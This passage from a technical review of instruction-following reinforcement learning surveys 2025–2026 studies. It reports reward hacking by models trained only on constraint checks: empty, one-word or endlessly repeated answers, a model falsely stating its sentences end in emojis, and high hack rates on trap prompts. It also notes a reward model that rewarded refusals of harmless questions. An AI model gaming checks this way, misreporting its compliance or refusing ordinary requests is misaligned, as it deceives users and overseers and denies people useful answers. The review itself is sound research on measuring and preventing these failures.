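(The paper's introduction gives the final IFBench score as 45.9, which in its tables belongs to the trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.)

Training only on constraint checks lowered the model's GSM8K score by about a point. Its AlpacaEval 2 score fell by more than a third, losing more than half of what DPO had added. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm to other tests as slight, which is fair for GSM8K but not for AlpacaEval 2. AlpacaEval 2 doesn't append constraints to its requests, so the drop came from a change in how the model answers ordinary requests.

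GPT-4.1's ratings showed a similar decline on the constraint tests themselves. On both IFEval and IFBench, GPT-4.1 saw each prompt without its constraints and rated the responses from before IF-RLVR higher than those from after.

The flower-shop response is the extreme case because it only repeated its required keywords in bold. Repeating its six-word sequence about 160 times would meet every constraint in the prompt.

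The stable GSM8K score may also not reflect some loss of mathematical ability. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on constraints alone and tested them on AIME, a mathematics competition much harder than GSM8K. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. As training went on, the models solved fewer problems, with either four or 32 attempts per problem.

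Wei and colleagues traced much of this to responses increasingly opening with an answer instead of a derivation. On AIME problems, the first token that the trained models favoured had typically ranked 14th to 18th in the starting models, with an average probability of 1.9% in one and 0.4% in the other. Controlling the opening changed how often the models found a solution, so they could probably still reason but did so less. Each configuration had only one training run. Both models also started without the fine-tuning that Tülu 3 had, so the effect on a finished assistant could be smaller.

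### Quality and length in the 2026 replications

Yoon and colleagues measured constraint satisfaction and response quality on the same IFBench responses. They trained five model settings on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each, and used GPT-5.6 Sol to rate how well the responses answered the request. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, but quality fell in all five settings, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

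The constraints themselves could have forced some of that loss. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts that a model passed both before and after training. The constraint can't explain that decline, because the model had already written a better answer that met it. On prompts that the model failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points, though the constraints may have forced part of that drop.

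The decline on prompts the models had already passed is the best evidence that constraint-only training causes reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving at what it is meant to measure. The judge may have marked down some acceptable short answers for lack of depth, but others were too short to be acceptable. One trained model, asked to explain relativistic speed with an emoji at the end of every sentence, wrote a single sentence on the topic and then stated that every sentence ends with an emoji.

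Yoon and colleagues also ran three checklist tests, AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, which give nine scores per model. If IF-RLVR taught models to follow instructions in general, most of these should rise. Only 14 of the 45 did:

| Model | Scores that rose | Usefulness, before and after | Format, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 of 9 | 51.1 → 40.9 | 50.7 → 50.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 3 of 9 | 54.9 → 50.9 | 51.5 → 55.1 |
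| Qwen3-4B | 3 of 9 | 60.3 → 52.6 | 55.6 → 56.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 6 of 9 | 63.3 → 62.6 | 57.7 → 63.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 2 of 9 | 58.9 → 50.0 | 51.4 → 55.4 |

The last two columns are ComplexBench scores. The Format score, which is closest to the training constraints, rose in four of the five settings. The Usefulness score, which covers whether the answer is helpful and factually correct, fell in all five. It fell less in thinking mode, perhaps because the model can work out a full answer that also passes the constraint checks.

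*LIFT* followed one run over time. Its researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain with a reward of 1 for meeting every constraint and almost nothing otherwise, and checked 200 responses to held-out prompts every ten steps:

| | Start | Step 180 | Step 390 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 114 | 28.5 | 18 |
| High-scoring responses under 30 words | – | 28.5% | 38% |

One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times. The model answered with the single word "China" and earned the full reward. The reward had already levelled off at its maximum by step 180, so later training shortened the answers with no measurable benefit.

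By step 180, the model had gained 16 points on IFBench and five on IFEval. It had lost 1.8 points on AdvancedIF and 0.8 on ComplexBench, small drops for a model whose typical answer had shrunk by three quarters. The length figures come from prompts like those in training, so the model may still have answered other kinds of prompt more normally. Tülu 3's large drop on AlpacaEval 2 suggests that models don't always do so.

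The problem also appears in long responses. Another prompt in the same run asked for the number of solutions to an equation and required quotation marks nested three levels deep. The model wrote nested quotation marks around the numbers from 1 to 427. A check for falling response length would have missed both this response and the flower-shop loop.

### Counting exploits with trap prompts

Guo and colleagues looked for exploits directly, with prompts designed to tempt a model into one. A typical trap asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>". A verifier that looks only for the brackets will accept "<<title>>" itself. For each trap the researchers listed the exploits to look for, of four kinds: copied placeholders, copied section markers, list entries with nothing in them, and a character or word repeated to reach a count. The measure is

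hack rate = traps where the response matches a listed exploit / all traps

The traps play no part in the reward, so the model cannot learn to avoid them. When only scripts decided the reward, the hack rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct peaked at 66%. The traps invite exploits, so the rate on ordinary prompts would be lower. IFEval didn't reveal the problem. A model trained without the check on intent had a high hack rate but scored 90.0% on IFEval, above the 87.43% of the best model trained with the check.

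Tsymboi and colleagues describe a model failing on a prompt that was not designed to trick it. The system prompt told the model to write its whole answer as an acrostic, with the first letters of the lines spelling "EXAMPLE". The user asked how many people in a sample of 250 would have allergies if one in five Americans has them. The model wrote only the letters of "EXAMPLE", one per line, and did not answer the question.

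These teams had a reason to look for failures, because each proposes a remedy. But Pyatkin and colleagues, who introduced the method, reported the same kind of decline, and the teams used different models, data and measures.

### The KL penalty removes the gain with the loss

A stronger KL penalty might seem the obvious safeguard, since it keeps the model close to one that wrote proper answers. Guo and colleagues added a penalty and still found high hack rates. Yoon and colleagues tried seven strengths on Qwen3-1.7B:

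| | Constraint satisfaction | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 |
| β = 0.001 | 41.44 | 2.16 |
| β = 0.05 | 23.00 | 3.98 |

At the strongest penalty setting, the model kept its quality but learned almost nothing about constraints, because the penalty discourages every change from the starting model, including useful ones. Runs that also reward the content of the answer produced better results.

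### Which constraints do the most damage

Constraints on individual words suffer most. For Tülu 3 8B, Pyatkin and colleagues give these IFBench scores by category:

| Category | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7.0 | 48.1 | +41.1 |
| Format | 35.2 | 64.3 | +29.1 |
| Sentence | 13.3 | 36.7 | +23.4 |
| Count | 45.3 | 53.1 | +7.8 |

Yoon and colleagues compared the same four categories across their five settings. Word constraints again had the largest gain in satisfaction, but also the largest fall in quality and a marked drop in length.

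A rule that applies to every word is easier to follow in a short answer. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of breaking the rule at each word. A 100-word explanation then passes 13% of the time, a 20-word one 67% and a single word 98%. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so it will favour the short ones even though the reward has no length term. Minimum lengths and required keywords favour longer responses instead, and the easiest way to satisfy them is to repeat text.

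Constraints that are part of the task may avoid this, since an empty response can't, for example, state the right assumptions. In *SciIF*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 910 science problems with constraints such as stating the assumptions or checking the units. After SFT and reinforcement learning, the share of responses that met every constraint rose from 2.1% to 7.0%, correct answers from 24.3% to 31.7%, and the IFEval score from 80.4% to 83.2%. Most of the gain in correct answers came from SFT, though. Reinforcement learning added 1.5 points, or about five problems out of 334, so the result mainly shows that this kind of reward did no visible harm.

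### From small models to large ones

The models in the constraint-only runs have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, so some of the results may not apply to larger models. But the verifier gives an empty answer the full reward regardless of model size, so this kind of training rewards empty answers in any model.

The strength of the incentive to be brief probably depends on the model's ability. Suppose a better model breaks the word rule at only 0.1% of words. Its 100-word explanation passes 90% of the time and its one-word answer almost always, so the advantage of being brief shrinks from 85 points to less than ten. Many of its groups would contain only full answers that pass, and those groups would provide no training signal. Harder constraints would increase the advantage of short answers again.

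The results from Yoon and colleagues only partly fit this. Qwen3-4B lost less usefulness than Qwen3-1.7B, both with thinking (0.7 points against 4.0) and without it (7.7 against 10.2). But Tülu 3, the largest of the three models, lost 8.9 points. It comes from a different family and was trained differently, so three models are too few to isolate the effect of size.

Developers also rarely train on constraints alone. A large model whose reinforcement learning is mostly on maths, code and conversation has other rewards that an empty answer would not earn. The small runs therefore can't be used to predict how much quality a released model loses, but the drop in quality they show has also appeared in developers' own work. In early experiments for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a verifier-only reward undid some of what the model had learned from human preferences. Yoon and colleagues found that the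 released OLMo 3 models had higher constraint scores and lower quality after a stage that mixed constraints with other tasks.

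## The mathematics of conflicting goals

Training on constraint checks alone lowers quality because the reward doesn't depend on how well the response answers the request. The natural remedy is to reward quality too, but what the model learns then depends on how the training algorithm combines the two goals. A few calculations show what can go wrong.

### What the verifier reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues start from the probability of a response y given both a request x and a constraint c. Bayes' rule splits it up:

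p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every response, so the best response is the one that maximises

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first term depends on whether the response meets the constraint, which the verifier checks. The second term is the log-probability of the response given only the request, and it has no counterpart in the verifier reward.

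Suppose a model receives the photosynthesis request without its three constraints. Nearly all of its answers explain the topic, and about 1% of them happen to meet the constraints. One answer in a million is empty.

| Kind of answer | Share, request alone | Share, given that the constraints are met | Verifier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation that breaks a constraint | about 99% | 0 | below 1 |
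| Full answer | 1% | 99.99% | 1 |
| Empty answer | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1 |

Bayes' rule removes the first row and keeps the other two in their original ratio of 10,000 to 1. The verifier gives those two rows the same reward.

In theory, the KL penalty should supply something like the missing term. A model that maximises reward minus the penalty produces equally rewarded answers in the same ratio as the starting model. But at the usual settings, the penalty on an empty answer is tiny compared with its reward of 1, so sampling noise could easily outweigh the penalty's effect on that ratio.

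Rewarding the second term directly is harder than it looks. A text's probability shrinks with every token, so short texts have an advantage. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average log-probability per token was −1.50 before training and −5.91 after training on constraint checks alone. At those rates, a 60-token explanation totals −90 and an eight-token empty answer totals −47, so the total favours the empty answer. Yoon and colleagues therefore tested the average per token, which favours the explanation. They added a bonus of up to 0.1 that grew with this average, for any response that passed at least one check:

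| Qwen3-1.7B | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Log-probability per token | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraint checks only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checks plus likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |

The bonus raised the likelihood, but quality ended even lower than without it. The model had learned to repeat itself, because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. The share of unique two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177. Evidently, likelihood is a usable sign of a normal answer only within limits, and Yoon and colleagues' own method, CALIF, rewards a middle range of likelihood.

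### Weighted sums and the Pareto front

With a separate reward for quality, training has two goals, and the usual approach is to maximise a weighted sum of them. Suppose a developer could end up with any of three policies. The first two columns give the share of responses that meet the constraints and the share that answer the request well. The others give the weighted sum, with the weight on constraints first:

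| Policy | Constraints | Quality | 30/70 | 50/50 | 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. None of these three dominates another, so all are on the Pareto front. With weight w on constraints, A scores 0.3 + 0.6w and C scores 0.9 − 0.6w. B never has the highest weighted sum, because it beats A only if w is below 0.42 and beats C only if w is above 0.58. A developer who adjusted the weights to get a balanced model would see the best policy jump from C to A as w passed 0.5.

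Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, call a policy "supported" if it maximises some weighted sum with positive weights. B is unsupported because it lies below the straight line from A to C.

In *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) train agents to be accurate while making few calls to outside tools. They avoid the problem partly by ranking responses by dominance. If A, B and C are single responses and a fourth, D, scores 0.85 and 0.25, then A dominates D, but with 70/30 weights D still earns 0.67 and B only 0.55. Ranking by dominance puts A, B and C in the first rank and D in the second, and the method never gives a response a higher advantage than one in a better rank.

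A developer could also beat B without further training by flipping a coin for each prompt to choose between A and C. Both average scores would be 0.6, which dominates B. If any such mixture is allowed, the front has no dents and a weighted sum misses nothing of value. Lee, Cho and Park describe this assumption as an idealisation for a single trained model.

The mixture is also worse for the user than its averages suggest. At most 30% of A's responses can both meet the constraints and answer the request well, because only 30% answer it well. The same limit applies to C, because only 30% of its responses meet the constraints, so the mixture also does both at most 30% of the time. B could do both up to 55% of the time, if the responses that meet the constraints are also the ones that answer well.

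Few papers report this joint figure. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports it for science questions that require a set answer format. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B answered 66.6% of ScienceQA questions correctly but never used the format, so its joint score was zero. After GRPO with the two rewards added together, 74.1% of responses had the right format, 67.9% were correct and 54.0% were both. On GPQA, a much harder test, the same model's corresponding figures were 17.0%, 29.5% and 6.3%.

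If the goal is a high joint score, a developer can reward it directly by multiplying the two rewards, so that a response is rewarded only if it meets both goals. Liang and colleagues also tried this, with mixed results. On GPQA, multiplying the rewards raised the joint score of DeepSeek-R1-1.5B from 6.3% to 9.6%, but for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct it gave 11.2%, compared with 21.2% from adding them. A product gives no credit for progress on one goal alone, which may explain the poor result for Qwen, where few early responses met both goals.

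### Summed rewards in GRPO

GRPO adds a further difficulty because it rescales rewards within each group, so a response that meets two goals can get no more reinforcement than one that meets only one. Suppose each group has two responses, scored on two rewards that are each worth 0 or 1. In one group the responses' total rewards are 0 and 1, and in another they are 0 and 2. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives advantages of −1 and +1 in both groups.

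Liu, Dong and colleagues (January 2026), in *GDPO*, pointed this out and proposed normalising each reward separately before adding them:

advantage = normalised constraint reward + normalised quality reward

The first group still gets −1 and +1, because its responses differ on only one reward. The second gets −2 and +2. (Liu and colleagues print 0.71 and 1.41, because they divide by one less than the group size when computing the standard deviation.) A last step rescales the advantages over the whole training batch, so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that in general, when rewards are summed, GRPO's advantages depend only on the totals and lose any information about which goals a response met.

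The four photosynthesis answers show the effect of normalising each reward separately. Here, each answer gets a constraint reward of 1 only if it passes every check, and a quality reward of 1 if it explains the topic. The GDPO column omits the final rescaling.

| Response | Constraints | Quality | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-mention answer | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| Essay | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
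| Empty answer | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.73 |
| Full answer | 1 | 1 | +1.73 | +1.58 |

GRPO treats the three flawed answers alike because each has a total of 1. GDPO penalises the empty answer most, but only because poor quality is the rarer failing in this group. If a second empty answer replaces the essay, the figures swap, so the empty answers get −0.42 and the one-mention answer gets −0.73. GDPO would therefore penalise empty answers less as they became more common, which is the reverse of what is needed to stop a model drifting towards them.

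Separate normalisation also recovers less than Liu and colleagues suggest. When two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every response in a group, the normalised rewards cancel exactly, leaving every advantage at zero. This happens in an example that Liu and colleagues give, where three responses earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, although they state that GDPO would give these responses non-zero advantages.

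#### The GDPO experiments

The main experiment resembles a request with a constraint. The model had to call the right software tool, with the right inputs, and put its reasoning, tool calls and answer in a fixed format. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, five times per method. These are average scores on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, in percent:

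| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.88 | 4.74 |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.18 | 76.33 |
| 1.5B | GRPO, no division by standard deviation | 29.26 | 0 |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.81 | 80.66 |
| 3B | None | 31.90 | 58.37 |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.20 | 81.64 |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.87 | 82.23 |

GDPO did better on both goals, though by less than a point on the larger model's format score. The third row shows the results of a simpler fix, which is to leave out the division. Totals of 0 and 1 then give advantages of ±0.5 and totals of 0 and 2 give ±1, so the two cases are distinct, but the model trained this way never learned the format.

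In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded two conflicting goals: correct answers to maths problems and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. They tested three models on five benchmarks. GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. On AIME problems, DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 55.4% before training, 50.2% after GRPO and 53.1% after GDPO, so both methods lost some accuracy in making responses shorter.

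Changing the weights did little to prevent this. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses ran over the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. The length reward was much easier to earn, and the model maximised it first whatever its weight. What worked better was to make the easy reward conditional on the hard one:

length reward = 1 if the response is short enough and correct, and 0 otherwise

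With this rule and GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose to 57.7%, above the starting model, and the share of responses that exceeded the limit fell from 85.6% to 12.3%. With the same rule and GRPO, accuracy was 53.3% and 29.2% of responses exceeded the limit. For the photosynthesis prompt, a conditional reward would give no credit for three correct bullets unless they also explained something.

Liang and colleagues' comparison with GRPO is less favourable to GDPO. Replacing GRPO with GDPO raised the joint score on GPQA from 6.3% to 8.7% for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, barely changed it for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and slightly lowered it for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. On tool calling, GDPO raised format accuracy from 64% to 94%, a much larger gain than Liu and colleagues found. On helpfulness and safety, the two methods performed almost equally. Liang and colleagues argue that GDPO is still a form of implicit weighting,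 and the swap in the photosynthesis example supports this. Their alternative, PRISM, learns a separate set of prompt-like parameters for each reward and combines the resulting next-token scores as the model writes. It had the highest joint score in all six of their science comparisons, but with two rewards it needs about three times the computation per token.

### When a step toward one goal harms another

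Normalisation affects how much each goal counts, but even a well-weighted update can help one goal and harm another. The gradient of a goal is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that goal fastest. If g₁ is the gradient for constraints and g₂ the gradient for quality, a step of size η along g₁ changes quality by approximately

η × (g₁ · g₂)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. If the inner product is negative, the gradients conflict, and a step toward better constraint scores lowers quality.

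A model has billions of parameters, but two are enough for an example. Let g₁ = (4, 0), g₂ = (−0.5, 1) and η = 0.01:

| Direction of the step | Change in constraints | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| g₁ alone: (4, 0) | +0.160 | −0.020 |
| g₁ + g₂: (3.5, 1) | +0.140 | −0.0075 |
| (0.2, 1) | +0.008 | +0.009 |

The plain sum of the gradients still lowers quality because g₁ is so much larger, even though the third direction improves both goals. Conflicting gradients therefore don't force a trade-off. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) object to weighted losses for this reason in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. Their method starts from the weighted gradient and corrects it toward directions that help the goal doing worst, with a cap so that the correction can't override the user's weights.

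Such a correction eventually stops working, at what Chen and colleagues call a Pareto-critical point. There, no small step improves every goal, or equivalently, some weighted average of the gradients is zero. With two goals, this means that the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or that one of them is zero. Every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto-critical, but the reverse doesn't hold, so training can stop at a poor compromise. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compromise* that strictly avoiding conflict makes this more likely, because reaching a point that is better for every goal may require one goal to get worse temporarily. Their method allows such a loss if the other goals gain enough. The geometric argument is sound, but experiments are needed to show how often language models get stuck in this way and whether gradient methods help when the goals are different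 skills.

#### The covariance version

Inner products of gradients are expensive to compute for a large model. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a similar rule that needs only the rewards of sampled responses. For a small training step that raises a combined score, limited by a KL penalty,

change in a goal ≈ η × covariance of that goal's reward with the combined score

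The covariance is computed across responses to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. It is positive when responses with higher combined scores also tend to score higher on the goal.

Suppose a model writes the one-mention answer 90% of the time and the empty answer 10% of the time. The verifier gives them 0.67 and 1, and a judge rates their quality at 0.9 and 0. If the combined score is the verifier reward alone, the covariance with quality is

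0.9 × 0.1 × (0.67 − 1) × (0.9 − 0) = −0.027

A step with η = 1 should therefore lower average quality from 0.81 to about 0.78, which is close to the exact result. After seven such steps, the model would write the empty answer more than half the time. If the quality reward is added with more than about 27% of the total weight, average quality rises instead of falling. This threshold depends on the two answers, and the covariance changes as the model does.

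Lu and Jiang tested the rule on IFEval prompts, with rewards for constraint following, helpfulness and brevity. Under a fixed weighted sum of these rewards, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gained 0.19 on constraint following and lost 0.04 on helpfulness, both on scales from 0 to 1. Helpfulness was by far the least closely linked to the combined score, and its covariance with that score was negative on 42% of training prompts. But the average covariance was slightly positive, so the rule predicts a tiny gain in helpfulness. The observed loss may be partly noise, since the standard deviation over three runs was 0.03.

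The rule failed more clearly on summarisation. Summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four, and their coverage of the source fell from 0.241 to 0.054, although only 1.9% of training prompts had a negative covariance. Lu and Jiang attribute this to the rule describing a single small step, which means it can fail to predict the result of hundreds of steps.

They also tested whether combining the goals caused such losses. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 53.5% when they rewarded only accuracy and 35.9% when they also rewarded clarity and brevity, so most of the damage came from the combination. The interference also depended heavily on the model. They trained three models with ten methods each and found interference in 19 of the 30 runs, but 18 of those were on two versions of Qwen2.5. With Qwen3-1.7B, eight of the ten methods improved performance on all three goals.

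### Measuring how far rewards conflict

Before training, a developer can look for conflict between two goals by scoring existing responses with a reward model for each goal and comparing the rankings. Lee, Cho and Park did this with responses from a model that had been through SFT but had not been optimised for either goal. The rankings can be compared using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two reward models put the responses in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. Another measure is agreement, the share of response pairs that both reward models order the same way, which would be about 50% by chance.

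| Data | Goals | Rank correlation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, dialogue | Harmless and helpful | −0.652 | 26.0% |
| BeaverTails, dialogue | Harmless and helpful | −0.657 | 26.1% |
| BeaverTails, dialogue | Humorous and helpful | −0.431 | 35.6% |
| HH-RLHF, dialogue | Humorous and helpful | −0.351 | 38.3% |
| Reddit posts, summarisation | Good summary and faithful | −0.191 | 43.6% |

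In dialogue, the more helpful of two responses was usually the less harmless one. In summarisation, the two goals were nearly independent, and there was little trade-off between them. When Lee, Cho and Park used a different reward model for summary quality, their method produced almost the same summaries whatever weights the user chose. Even training a separate model for each weighting produced results that varied only slightly.

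These correlations describe the reward models' scores, which may not measure the goals accurately. On HH-RLHF, the harmlessness model rewarded refusals to answer innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second harmlessness model, which Lee, Cho and Park had not used in training, penalised the same refusals. Some of the apparent conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness on that dataset therefore comes from a faulty reward. But the correlation is just as strong on BeaverTails, where the prompts are harmful and a refusal is often right, so faulty scoring probably isn't the whole explanation.

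The conflict between following constraints and writing a good response probably varies from prompt to prompt. Requiring three bullet points hardly limits an explanation of photosynthesis, but banning repeated words ruins a recipe. An average correlation near zero could hide both cases, much as the average covariance for helpfulness did on IFEval. GRPO compares responses to one prompt at a time, so the correlation within each prompt is the useful figure.

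Even an accurate measurement made before training covers only responses the model already writes. If a model never produces a full answer that meets a hard constraint, its samples will show a conflict that better training might remove. The calculations also can't predict whether a judge's score will remain a good guide to quality once the model is trained to raise it. Answering both questions requires training runs that reward both constraint following and content.

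## Training runs that reward constraints and content together

Training on constraints alone goes wrong because an empty answer and a full one receive the same reward. Researchers have tried to distinguish them by supplementing the verifier reward with, for example, a reward model's score, a check that the answer looks natural, or constraints on the content. In the experiments that measured both goals, these additions protected answer quality but removed much of the gain in constraint satisfaction.

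### A bonus from a reward model

Pyatkin and colleagues tried this first, after their own model repeated keywords instead of solving the flower-shop problem. They scored responses with an openly available reward model from the Tülu 3 project and used the score S to adjust the verifier reward V:

- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less
- V if the response passes no checks

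The threshold was set at 7 because that is close to the reward model's average score. Only passing the threshold counts, so the language model gets no extra reward for raising a score that is already above 7. This should make it less likely to learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Suppose each check on the photosynthesis prompt is worth one point, and the reward model gives 9 to the three real explanations and 2 to the empty answer:

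| Response | Checks passed | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|
| One-mention answer | 2 | 3 |
| Empty answer | 3 | 2.5 |
| Full answer | 3 | 4 |
| Essay | 1 | 2 |

The full answer and the one-mention answer now beat the empty one. The essay still doesn't, because a good score is worth only 1.5 points more than a bad one. On a prompt with six constraints, an empty answer that met them all would earn 5.5 points and beat a good explanation that missed two.

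These are the results for Tülu 3 8B:

| | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checks plus reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The bonus prevented most of the drop on AlpacaEval 2, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19.1 points to 4.5. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the new model as slightly lower on instruction following, but this understates the gap of almost 15 points on IFBench. The comparison is imperfect because the run with the bonus sampled eight responses per prompt instead of the usual 16. Its scores also come from step 1,100, so a longer run might have closed some of the gap.

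### CALIF and the likelihood region

Yoon and colleagues propose CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), which needs no reward model. It uses the probability of the response given the request alone, a term that the verifier reward leaves out. Rewarding that probability without limit had taught a model to repeat itself, so CALIF gives a bonus only when the probability falls within a range called the likelihood region.

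Before training, the starting model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. CALIF then takes the average log-probability per token of each answer, given only the request. The answer written with the constraints sets the lower bound, and the answer written without them sets the upper bound. During training, the reward for a response depends on where its own average falls:

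| Average log-probability | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below the lower bound | Verifier reward |
| Between the bounds | Verifier reward + 0.1, if the response passes at least one check |
| Above the upper bound | 0 |

A response below the lower bound fits the request less well than the model's answers did before training, so it gets no bonus. A response above the upper bound is more predictable than a normal unconstrained answer, which can be a sign of repetition. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, CALIF gives no bonus and applies only the upper bound.

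Suppose the bounds for the photosynthesis prompt are −1.5 and −0.6. The full answer has 60 tokens and a total log-probability of −72, an average of −1.2 per token. This is within the bounds, so the reward is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. The empty answer has eight tokens and a total of −47, an average of −5.9, so its reward stays at 1. An answer that met the constraints by repeating one phrase might average −0.3, which is above the upper bound, so it would also get no bonus.

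A bonus of 0.1 makes little difference in some groups. If the one-mention answer and the essay are also inside the region, the empty answer's advantage falls only from +0.90 to +0.68, so training still reinforces that answer. But if all the responses in a group pass every check, their rewards differ only by the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that difference. In a group of two, the full answer gets an advantage of +1 and the empty one −1, whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.001. This may be why quality held up with all six bonus sizes that Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1.

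They compared CALIF with constraint-only training on the same five model settings. These are averages:

| | Before | Checks only | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench, constraint satisfaction | 26.98 | 44.93 | 34.64 |
| IFBench, response quality (1–10) | 4.51 | 2.96 | 4.59 |
| AdvancedIF, single-turn prompts with every criterion met | 28.3 | 27.6 | 31.8 |
| ComplexBench, usefulness | 57.7 | 51.4 | 57.6 |

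CALIF kept less than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction but avoided the loss of quality. Quality barely changed (+0.01) on prompts that a model passed both before and after training. It fell by 0.28 on prompts passed only after training, far less than under constraint-only training. GPT-5.6 Sol also compared the two methods' responses, with each pair presented in both orders. CALIF won 1,065 of 1,500 comparisons and lost 222.

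On the three checklist tests, CALIF beat the starting model on 40 of 45 scores, while constraint-only training beat it on 14. Three of the five scores that CALIF did not improve were for usefulness on ComplexBench, where it fell slightly in three settings and rose slightly in the other two. CALIF seems to preserve usefulness without improving it, which fits its design because both bounds come from the starting model's own answers.

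#### Removing the bounds, or replacing them

Yoon and colleagues removed each bound in turn on Qwen3-1.7B:

| | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |
| No lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| No upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |

Without the lower bound, an empty answer earns the same bonus as a full one, and the model ends up much like one trained on constraints alone. Removing the upper bound makes responses longer and lowers their quality. Each bound is noisy because it depends on one sampled answer, but the results barely changed when Yoon and colleagues estimated each bound from eight answers and made the region between them narrower or wider.

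A KL penalty strong enough to fully preserve quality raised constraint satisfaction by only 0.78 points, compared with 6.56 for CALIF. The KL penalty is based on the whole prompt, so it holds the model to its old way of handling constraints, including its failures. CALIF's region is based on the request alone, so the model can find new ways to meet a constraint while still answering naturally. CALIF largely preserved quality even with no KL penalty.

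Yoon and colleagues also replaced the likelihood region with a judge model, which gave the 0.1 bonus to responses it scored above its own average. The judge was the starting model in one version and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B in the other.

| Model | Source of the bonus | Constraint satisfaction | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Likelihood region | 29.78 | 5.23 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Starting model as judge | 28.11 | 4.64 |
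| Tülu 3 8B | Larger judge | 26.89 | 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | Likelihood region | 43.33 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | Starting model as judge | 39.33 | 5.23 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | Larger judge | 41.00 | 5.32 |

For both models, the larger judge gave the best quality and CALIF gave the best constraint satisfaction. The judges had an advantage on quality because they used the same grading prompt in training that GPT-5.6 Sol used in the evaluation. CALIF's main advantage is that it takes little compute. It needs at most one extra pass of the starting model over each response, and that model is already in memory for the KL penalty.

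### Programs combined with a judge model

CALIF still checks only constraints that a program can verify. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) also rewards constraints that a model has to judge. A program gives the response 1 if it meets every constraint on length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, gives it 1 if it meets all the others, such as those on style and content. The reward is the average of the two scores, so an empty answer that passes the program's check but fails the model's gets only 0.5.

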